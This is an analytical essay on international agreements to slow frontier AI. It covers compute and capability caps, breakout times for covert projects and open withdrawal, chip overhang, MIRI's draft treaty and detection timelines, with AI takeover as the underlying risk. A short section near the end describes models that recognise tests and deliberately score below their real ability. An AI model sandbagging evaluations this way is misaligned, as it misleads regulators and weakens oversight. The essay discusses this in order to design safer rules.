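The AI Futures Project once came close to Amodei's position. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought that the ideal system was probably a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors. Their example was a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, or about 11% over a year. Companies would have a reason to use safer methods, even less efficient ones, because these would leave them more room to advance. But Lifland and colleagues warned that the system would take longer to prepare, and that its subjective judgements would make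 it more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

By December, Lifland opposed safety-based pacing as the main approach for now. He agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he thinks the state of risk assessment makes disputed judgements unavoidable. An auditor can count the chips a company uses for research, even if some jobs are hard to classify, but no comparable count shows whether a model is safe enough. A company might therefore pass a safety test because the test was weak, whereas a compute cap would slow it even if nobody understood the danger.

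The two sides also disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States' lead over China is far too short to allow that without an international agreement. Larsen and Dean expect that the year gained from their 15% cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable system, such as the international deal in *AI 2040*.

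## Models of a country that leaves the agreement or cheats

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. One of its supplements estimates how fast a country could develop AI in secret after signing the deal.

At the start of the scenario, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. The United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and their inspection system is ready in 2030. They then raise the capability cap together in steps until the mid-2030s, when they hold it at TED-AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that AIs at this level stay inside guarded data centres and spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe. The two countries allow superintelligence in 2040.

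AI keeps improving under the deal, mainly because companies train it on more and more chips. They must publish their algorithms but may keep their model weights secret, and regulators forbid the most dangerous methods. Progress through more chips is preferred because inspectors can watch chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. This approach slows a covert project, but it also means that a country leaving openly would have a vast stock of chips.

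### How many chips a covert project could have

One estimate, with an 80% interval, is that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power for a covert project without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. It assumes that China begins a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The median is 1.5 million H100e, which doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team that made the estimate, gives the median as roughly 0.5% of the world's total and suggests that an American covert project could probably reach a similar size, though the team has studied that case less.

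The two medians agree if the world has about 300 million H100e when the deal begins. That is plausible, since the scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million for December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year, which gives nearly the same figure for that date. With a world total of 300 million, the 80% interval runs from 300,000 to 4.2 million H100e.

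One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median estimate.

### Why a year of open work takes more than a decade in secret

In that branch, the covert project would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and ASI in about 2044. A reader asked Kokotajlo and colleagues why the project would need more than ten years to do work that the leading companies were about to finish in one.

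A co-author replied that the main reason is that the covert project has far fewer chips. At the start of 2029, about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100e are doing AI research. The covert project has 500,000, about one two-hundredth as many.

Research speeds up less than in proportion to chips, so a project with one two-hundredth of the chips would be less than 200 times slower. The AI Futures Project has estimated that ten times the chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, an intelligence explosion that would take one year with the full number of chips would take about 41 years with one two-hundredth of them, which is much longer than the branch allows.

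Part of the explanation is that 100 million H100e is the total for all companies, which compete and repeat each other's work, while the year of open work would be that of one leading company. A comment for the project in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. That gap stretches one year of open work to about 11 years, close to the scenario's answer. The covert project also gets some help from the algorithms everyone else publishes.

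The result depends heavily on the project's size. If a project with 500,000 H100e takes 14 years to reach ASI, the same rule gives about six and a half years for the median project and about three years for a project at the top of the interval. But Alexander reports that the group calculated "somewhere north of a decade" for a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power, a share slightly above the top of the interval. He may have combined the size of the largest plausible project with a date for a smaller one. Published algorithms could also make a covert project's speed depend less on its own chips than the rule implies.

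Hardware failures could also slow a covert project. One commenter believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half of the hidden chips failed every five years and nobody replaced them, 500,000 chips would shrink to 125,000 in ten years, and research would be about 2.6 times slower than with all 500,000.

Most of the delay in the branch also comes before TED-AI. The covert project takes about 13 years to reach TED-AI and only about one more to reach ASI. A covert project that obtained a copy of the permitted AI in the mid-2030s would therefore avoid most of this delay. It might still need more than a year to reach ASI, because the project in the branch has until 2043 to collect better algorithms. The long covert breakout time therefore depends heavily on companies keeping the weights of permitted models secure.

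For the scenario as a whole, the comment for the project gives around a 10% chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other countries to speed up. This figure is higher partly because it includes projects that other countries discover but fail to stop in time.

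### Published algorithms

The deal requires companies to publish their algorithms, so a covert project can read them too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much of the legal companies' progress such a project could use under three levels of secrecy. It attributes half of the progress to algorithms and data and half to training compute. With full publication, two-thirds of the progress from algorithms and data would leak, and a tenth of the progress from compute would leak through stolen weights. The covert project could therefore use 38% of the legal companies' progress.

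| Rule on research | Progress a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information available to the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release selected information | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The table's author accepts the largest leak because publication could let outside researchers check whether AI is safe. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show why publication does not give a covert project everything. Much of what companies know, such as methods that work only at very large scale or on particular chips, is also hard to use elsewhere.

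A commenter on the scenario would prefer to punish researchers for spreading new methods, as the United States once did with radar research. Under this proposal, China and the United States would each place officials in the other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that this would reveal the methods to the two governments best able to run a covert project. Such secrecy would therefore hinder small groups more than it would hinder the states that signed the deal.

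A different critic doubts that regulators could hold back algorithmic progress, and expects them to slow it by no more than a factor of two. Officials would have to judge a stream of small improvements, some from countries with lenient regulators, and each would look too minor for a diplomatic fight. One of the scenario's authors has conceded in an interview that publishing algorithms removes some of the profit from inventing new ones but won't slow progress enough, so most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. If regulation does less than the authors hope, more progress leaks and the covert breakout takes less time.

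### A far more efficient method

The covert estimate also assumes that powerful AI will keep needing many chips. The human brain is evidence that learning can take much less computation. On Davidson and Houlden's figures, the brain uses about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. One H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 500,000 of them could do that many in about half an hour. If someone discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a shortage of chips would hardly slow a covert project.

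A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that there have rarely been sudden improvements that work with far fewer chips than the leading companies use. Researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without succeeding, which suggests that the problem is hard. The writer would worry more if there were reason to expect the search to get much more effort.

In the scenario, an enormous number of AIs at the level of top experts are doing research by the late 2030s. Regulators steer them towards safety, but safety research still produces some better algorithms as a side effect. The past record is therefore more reassuring about the early years of the deal than about the later ones.

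Ordinary progress could have the same effect more slowly. One commenter expects hardware and software each to improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000 every decade, so a system that costs $1 billion to train would cost $1 million to $10 million five years later. This is too fast for the scenario, because the deal deliberately slows software progress. Alexander still counts cheaper training among the reasons no such deal can last more than a few decades. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspectors can no longer find every place where someone might do it.

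### Disagreement among the authors

Members of the scenario team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and say they remain very uncertain. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says they tend to expect a smooth intelligence explosion lasting months or years once AI automates its own research, with "heated disagreement" in the team about the details.

The covert estimate also depends on whether the open work would take months or years. A covert project 11 times slower would need less than three years if the open work took three months instead of a year, and 33 years if it took three years. The range of chip numbers is only one part of the uncertainty, and the dates of 2043 and 2044 are best read as one case among many.

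### Why a later agreement shortens the interval

In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before Automated Coder, the point at which AI can replace a company's software engineers. One author thinks this would be early enough to keep the risk from covert projects low, but is much more worried about a deal that begins at Automated Coder or later.

A later start gives a cheating country better AI on the first day, so there is less work left and the AI does more of it. In the worked example from the growth equations, an open breakout takes 1.35 years from level 2 and 0.27 years from level 6. If a covert project is 12 times slower at every level, it takes about 16 years from level 2 and a little over three from level 6.

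The cheat would also have more chips. If the world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year, then after a one-year delay the same hidden percentage would provide 2.25 times as much computing power. By the rule that ten times the chips give five times the speed, the project would run almost 1.8 times as fast.

The paper's timeline predates the evidence of autumn 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed down. Automated Coder comes before SAR, so on that forecast a deal that starts a year ahead of Automated Coder would have to begin by the end of 2026. A deal in 2029 would come well after the point at which the paper starts to raise concerns, and its estimate of a decade for a covert breakout would no longer apply.

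### Open withdrawal and dry tinder

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the deal collapsing as a bigger risk than a covert project. It cites a co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is nearly 7% a year, and a deal meant to last 20 years would have a one-in-four chance of surviving intact. Alexander points to New START, the US-Russia nuclear arms treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

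A country that withdraws openly keeps all its chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the chips that build up during the deal to dry wood piled inside a city to help people study a fire at the gates. If the fire gets in, the wood makes it spread much faster.

He puts numbers on this from the scenario's own supplement:

1. The world's stock of chips grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about another 100-fold by 2040.
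2. Ten times the chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase therefore makes it 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times.
3. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

The calculation leaves out two things that would shorten the interval further. AI has already reached TED-AI by the mid-2030s, so a country that withdraws has less progress left to make. The country could also start using every method that companies had published but regulators had banned, which would give it a large advantage almost at once. In the breakout integral, the banned methods move the starting point closer to the dangerous level, and the extra chips raise the speed from there.

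Few countries and companies have enough chips to attempt a breakout in 2030, but many more acquire them under the deal. Davidson fears that a government that expects someone else to break out within days will be tempted to go first.

### From hours to decades

The table applies Davidson's method to both kinds of breakout. Each entry starts from a breakout that would take one year with the chips a leading company has at the start of the deal. The top row uses Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the chips make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The middle row uses the rule that ten times the chips give five times the speed, and the bottom row uses the sixfold slowdown from the modified AI Futures Model.

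| Speed gained from ten times the chips | Covert, 200 times fewer chips | Covert, 30 times fewer chips | Open, 100 times more chips | Open, 10,000 times more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 15 years | 6 years | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| 5 times | 41 years | 11 years | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 62 years | 14 years | 10 days | 7 hours |

For covert projects with the same gap, the rows differ by a factor of two to four. For open withdrawal, they differ by a factor of up to about eleven. But in every row, a covert project takes years and open withdrawal takes weeks or less. Parrack's figure describes the speed of research at one moment. It doesn't account for a project with few chips using up the easy software ideas sooner, so the top row probably overstates how fast covert projects are.

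The shortest times are not credible as they stand. A commenter on the forum copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if researchers must wait a week for the result of an attempt, extra chips cannot shorten that wait. To fit a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to avoid almost every such wait. Another commenter notes that today's AI learns new skills mainly through retraining, which takes much longer than producing ideas.

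Ord's point about generation time implies that if a breakout needs four generations of AI and each takes at least a week, it lasts at least four weeks, whether the country has 100 or 10,000 times as many chips. Converting the chips from serving customers to research would also take time. Davidson's rule is based on estimates for a tenfold change, so applying it to a 10,000-fold change extrapolates far beyond the evidence. A breakout time of weeks in the late 2030s therefore seems easier to defend than one of hours.

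### Whether other countries could respond in time

The scenario acknowledges that dry tinder could make a failed deal more dangerous than no deal. It proposes that each country should build its new data centres where the other can easily destroy them. If one withdraws, both lose those chips and fall back on smaller reserves, split in about the same proportions as before the deal. Breakout times would then return to roughly their earlier length.

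The threat works only if the other side notices the withdrawal, decides what to do and acts before the breakout is over. In the Iran case, Heinonen allowed three or four weeks for inspectors to catch an undisguised violation and for the IAEA's board to take formal action. An open withdrawal from an AI deal would not have to be detected, but Davidson estimates that a breakout in 2033 would take only two weeks. In the Forethought post, he warns that a few days of deliberation could be fatal and doubts that leaders would choose to destroy much of their own economy.

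He adds that China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's chips and China has 20%, but they hold 80% and 8% of the reserves. After mutual destruction, America's advantage would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. By Parrack's conversion, American research would go from about 1.3 times the speed of China's to more than three times.

### The older debate about overhang

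Dry tinder is a version of an older worry called overhang, which AI Impacts defines as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their AI more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. It can be measured in factors of ten of training compute. A limit on compute leads to faster progress later only if two conditions hold: the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and companies can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

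Companies may not catch up completely when the limit ends, because they learn from each training run. A company that trains a model with 10^28 operations will do better if it trained one with 10^27 a year earlier. Slower AI progress also makes the jump smaller, because it brings in less revenue, attracts fewer researchers and gives them weaker tools.

That argument is weaker against the deal in *AI 2040*. The companies there keep training larger models and earning money from them, so they have the experience, staff and income as well as the chips. The deal mainly restricts their algorithms and their use of AI to improve AI, and a government could quickly lift both restrictions. If a limit had stopped companies from buying chips, lifting it would add much less capability in the short term.

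### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Davidson therefore leans towards the opposite design, at least at first. Countries would stop building chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the stock of chips stayed at its 2030 level, three years under the deal would not by themselves cut the time needed for an open breakout from a year in 2030 to two weeks. The time would still fall as the permitted AI improved.

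The drawback is that software leaks more easily than hardware. A covert project could copy more of the legal companies' progress, so its breakout would take less time. *AI 2040*'s design lengthens the covert interval and shortens the open one, and Davidson's does the reverse. *AI 2040* estimates a 50% chance that the deal breaks down and a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes it, which gives some support to Davidson's priority. But according to *AI 2040*, more chips would also let companies use safer, less efficient kinds of AI, which Davidson agrees is a large advantage.

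He is unsure which design is safer overall, but he argues for starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Countries can add chips later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route, whereas a government that has let companies build thousands of times more chips would find it very hard to make them destroy the surplus.

Someone at Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario for months, argues for a similar variant that relies on heavily restricting the supply of chips. This person thinks those restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds.

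Another commenter would go further and have governments destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The commenter expects that even if everyone then left the deal, it would take them 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading AI again. China's attempt to build its own advanced lithography machines is a rough comparison. China has been trying since about 2019, and Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers finished a prototype in 2025, with a government target of working chips by 2028. If China meets that target, this one part of the supply chain will have taken about nine years, even though the rest of the chain already existed.

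This would make open withdrawal very slow, but it would give more power to anyone with hidden chips. In one reply's scenario, a covert project has 100,000 chips in 2040. It has improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else has the chips to compete. Under *AI 2040*'s deal, the same project would have little advantage, because on Davidson's figures the rest of the world would have millions of times as much computing power and would already be using AI at the level of top experts.

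A complete shutdown of AI development could also leave an overhang if it spared the chip industry. Factories would keep expanding and engineers would keep designing better chips, so progress after a restart could be much faster than it is today. The commenter who raised this proposes reducing the number of chips and factories and banning research into more efficient ones, so that a country leaving the deal would take as long as possible to resume development.

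## How far below the dangerous level a cap must sit

A cap sits low enough if other countries could notice a violation and stop it before the violator reached the dangerous level. As a rule:

breakout time > time to detect a violation + time to respond

Nobody knows these times exactly, so regulators also have to choose how likely the rule must be to hold. The IAEA's modelling standards, for example, aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). For AI, the probability has to cover the response as well as the detection.

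The rule has to hold both for open withdrawal and for a covert project. Whichever leaves less time to spare determines how low the cap must be.

### A target of two to three years

The September proposal to design a pause around breakout time aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years. Its author wants to be confident that the actual time is at least one year, so that slow institutions can react. The target is longer than that because the author expects estimates for AI to be much less accurate than those for uranium, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

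The author thought that full RSI was only one to two years away, so a cap at the level of the best AI of September 2026 would miss this target. The author's instinct was therefore to delete the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion would also prevent distillation, in which other companies train their models on the outputs of the deleted ones.

Even deleting every model stronger than the best downloadable ones might not be enough. Those were six to eight months behind the leaders, so the deletion would add about that much, extending a breakout time of one to two years to roughly one and a half to two and two-thirds. The researchers who built the deleted models would also remember how, and could rebuild them faster. To reach three years, regulators would probably have to limit chips too.

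### How the margin of error changes the target

If breakout time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, the true time is as likely to be less than a third of the median as more than three times it.

If there is a 90% chance that the true breakout time lies within a factor of three of the median, there is a 5% chance that it is less than a third of the median. The chance of a breakout in less than a year is therefore 5% if the median is three years, and 15% if the median is two years.

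If the 90% interval is a factor of ten either way, a median of three years gives a range from about four months to 30 years. The chance that breakout takes less than a year rises to about 22%, and bringing it back to 5% requires a median of ten years.

The median breakout time must be at least R · k^(z/1.645), where R is the time needed to detect and respond, k is the factor of uncertainty in either direction, and z depends on the risk that regulators accept (1.645 for a 5% risk, 1.28 for 10%). The table gives this minimum when R is one year.

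| Accepted chance of a breakout in under a year | Median needed, factor of 3 either way | Median needed, factor of 10 either way |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 10% | 2.4 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 3 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 4.7 years | 26 years |

These figures assume that detection and response take exactly a year. If they could take anywhere from a third of a year to three years, keeping the risk to 5% requires a median breakout time of 4.7 years in the narrow case and about 13 in the wide one.

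### Which margin the forecasts support

The uncertainty in published forecasts is closer to a factor of ten than a factor of three, and in some it is larger. In 2023 Davidson gave a 50% chance that AI would go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years, and a 25% chance that it would take under one. A lognormal distribution with a median of three years and an uncertainty of a factor of ten gives a 22% chance of under one year.

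Metaculus users are less certain. In late 2024, the middle half of their forecast on casens's question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence ran from 12 to 142 months. A lognormal with those quartiles has a 90% interval that runs from a twentieth of the median to 20 times the median. With that much uncertainty, the median would have to be 20 years to keep the risk of breakout within a year at 5%. For the time to a superintelligent oracle, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast in October 2025 ran from 5 to 159 months, which implies a factor of almost 70 instead of 20.

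Some of this spread comes from vague milestones, which a treaty could define more precisely. Regulators could also measure how much the permitted AI helps researchers, which forecasters in 2024 could not do because that AI did not yet exist. In the worked example from the growth equations, knowing the progress multiplier at a cap of 6 reduced the gap between two estimates from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 1.2. METR's Thomas Kwa expected direct measures such as labour uplift to give much tighter forecasts than time horizons do.

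In autumn 2026, estimates of labour uplift at leading companies ranged from about 1.3 to 12. Estimates also depend on the choice of forecasting model. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, it forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than before. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which breakout estimates also depend on. Until measurements improve, regulators should plan for a factor of ten.

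### From a number of years to a level of AI

In the worked example, where the dangerous level is 10, these medians put the cap at 2.8 for a breakout time of one year and just below 0 for three years. AI begins to speed up research at level 0.

A breakout time of ten years requires a cap at about −7, which is seven years of human research below level 0. AI gives researchers no help below level 0, so lowering the cap by another unit there adds only one year. These numbers are invented, but in any model of this kind, a regulator who wants a very long breakout time soon has to set the cap at a level where AI is of little use to researchers.

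Few governments would accept a cap that low, so a median breakout time of ten years would have to come mostly from limiting the violator's chips. Under the AI Futures Project's rule for chips and speed, a violator with a tenth of the chips would take five times as long, so two years of work would take ten. Limiting chips would slow a country that openly withdraws only if it never had the other chips or if someone can destroy them.

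### Faster detection instead of a lower cap

A cap can sit closer to the dangerous level if detection and response are faster. At a 5% risk, each month saved lets regulators accept a median breakout time three months shorter with the narrow margin, or ten months shorter with the wide one.

Detection could be quick at known sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work inside laboratories and data centres, question staff and examine hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Finding hidden sites is a separate problem, with its own group of methods among the 28 catalogued in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. But the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to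 two years to get ready, so a cap that starts sooner has to allow for slower detection.

Thorough monitoring may also cost more than governments will pay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. The danger is that the rival secretly overtakes the leader, which would take 12 months if it began cheating at the start of the pause. With Gan's illustrative values, a 32% chance of catching the rival in time is enough to deter it, but a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

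To cut that to 5%, inspectors would have to find violations after an average of four months instead of 31. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for that much monitoring. The most monitoring that both would pay for gives about a 49% chance of catching a violation within 12 months. At that level, a 95% chance would require a breakout time of about four and a half years, even if the response were instant. Gan notes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of some of these values, so the example shows only how the cost of monitoring can require a lower cap.

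### Lowering the cap, and the floor under it

The September proposal would let an authority lower the cap when circumstances change. Suppose the cap permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes AI algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority would then consider ordering the deletion of Model 8 and lowering the cap to Model 7. The author calls this a toy example, because efficiency and capability do not correspond so neatly.

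Setting a cap below the level of the best open-weight model would restrain people who obey it without adding to the breakout time. Anyone can download the model's weights, and no authority can find and delete every copy, so a violator can always start from that model. If someone releases an open-weight model above the cap, the author would instead reduce the number of chips that any one owner may hold.

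In the worked example, if the cap is at 2 and someone releases the weights of a model at 6, breakout becomes five times faster. By the AI Futures Project's rule, regulators would then have to take away nine-tenths of a violator's chips to restore the original breakout time.

The cap may need to fall even if nobody leaks anything. In Gan's model, the two countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause while their AI stays the same. The rival's catch-up time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. If the rival began cheating after a year and inspectors caught it ten months later, the inspectors would meet a standard of detection within one year but still be too late. To prevent this, regulators would have to lower the cap, speed up detection or stop the growth in chips.

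### MIRI's limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), caps computation instead of capability.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
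|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Ban | More than two years |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Ban | More than ten weeks |

The ban starts below the amount of computation used to train many existing models, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit computation instead, which is easier to define and count.

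The last column explains another of their rules, that owners must keep any cluster of more than 16 H100e in a monitored facility. A cluster just under that size would need two years to reach the banned level. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes two years to train today would take eight months with next year's algorithms and less than three months with algorithms from the year after. A single invention can have a similar effect, as when the transformer cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets officials lower the thresholds.

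The September proposal starts from a breakout time and works back to a cap, whereas the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues does not state what breakout time its thresholds would give. The two also treat existing models differently. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many had open weights. The MIRI draft would let people keep using such models and would ban only large amounts of further training. This would limit what a law-abiding company could build from open-weight models, but a country that withdrew from the agreement could ignore the ban.

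Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that leaving the chips in place makes breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A decade is about the median breakout time that a factor-of-ten margin requires. They chose the more permissive design so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to stop violators.

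This choice has become harder to defend since they made it in 2025. They warn that once AI can substantially automate AI development, regulators must control how people run existing models as well as what they train. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is moving towards that point, but the draft focuses on training.

### Measuring models that recognise tests

A capability cap depends on tests, and a model that recognises a test may score below its real ability. Regulators would then set the cap too high. In the worked example, if a model tests at level 2 but is really at level 4, a breakout would take under eight months instead of 16.

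One reply is to limit quantities that a model cannot disguise, such as chips and training computation. Regulators could also use company records to measure how much AI speeds up research, as METR did at Anthropic. This measure is more relevant to breakout time than a test score, though METR's work shows how uncertain the estimate can be.

A limit on computation still requires tests of how capable models at the limit have become, because better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a fixed compute limit, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. In the MIRI draft, a technical body would test new models, but the threshold could still stay too high if a model hid its abilities. The remaining defence is to lower the cap to leave a wider margin.

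### Negotiating a cap that falls

Governments would be accepting a limit without knowing how low it might go, and each reduction could force companies to delete valuable models. Finke expects countries' views of AI's risks and benefits to change quickly, and warns that violations are more likely if a treaty leaves governments too little control. Finke also estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so lowering the cap to the Chinese level would hurt American companies far more than Chinese companies.

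Countries have agreed before to reduce their weapons below existing levels. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. But when those governments signed, they knew how many warships or warheads they were agreeing to give up.

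In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could undo a lower limit by refusing. Keeping the lower limit until both agreed to raise it would protect breakout time better, but would make countries less willing to sign the treaty.

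Another option is to agree on a schedule at the start, such as lowering the cap to a third of its level each year to match past gains in efficiency, and to negotiate only the exceptions. MIRI's *Summary* describes a review conference every three years. At the past rate, efficiency would improve 27-fold between conferences, so the conferences could not be the main way to adjust the cap.

### Why one year

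The September proposal concedes that one year is somewhat arbitrary, and defends it partly by noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. This is a weak reason, since leaders can meet sooner in an emergency. A better method is to add up the time each step would take, as Heinonen did for Iran. The MIRI draft gives times for some of the steps. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, and that governments would have five days to answer an inquiry. The slowest step may be deciding whether to impose sanctions or use force, and better inspection cannot speed that up.

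Finke uses a similar method to decide how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up with the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let the members resume development in time to stay ahead. MIRI asks for 12 months because it wants time to ensure that a departing country cannot build superintelligence.

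The median breakout time has to grow in proportion to the period governments choose. If detection and response take four months, keeping the risk to 5% requires a median of one year with the narrow margin and just over three years with the wide one. If they take two years, the median has to be six years with the narrow margin and 20 years with the wide one.
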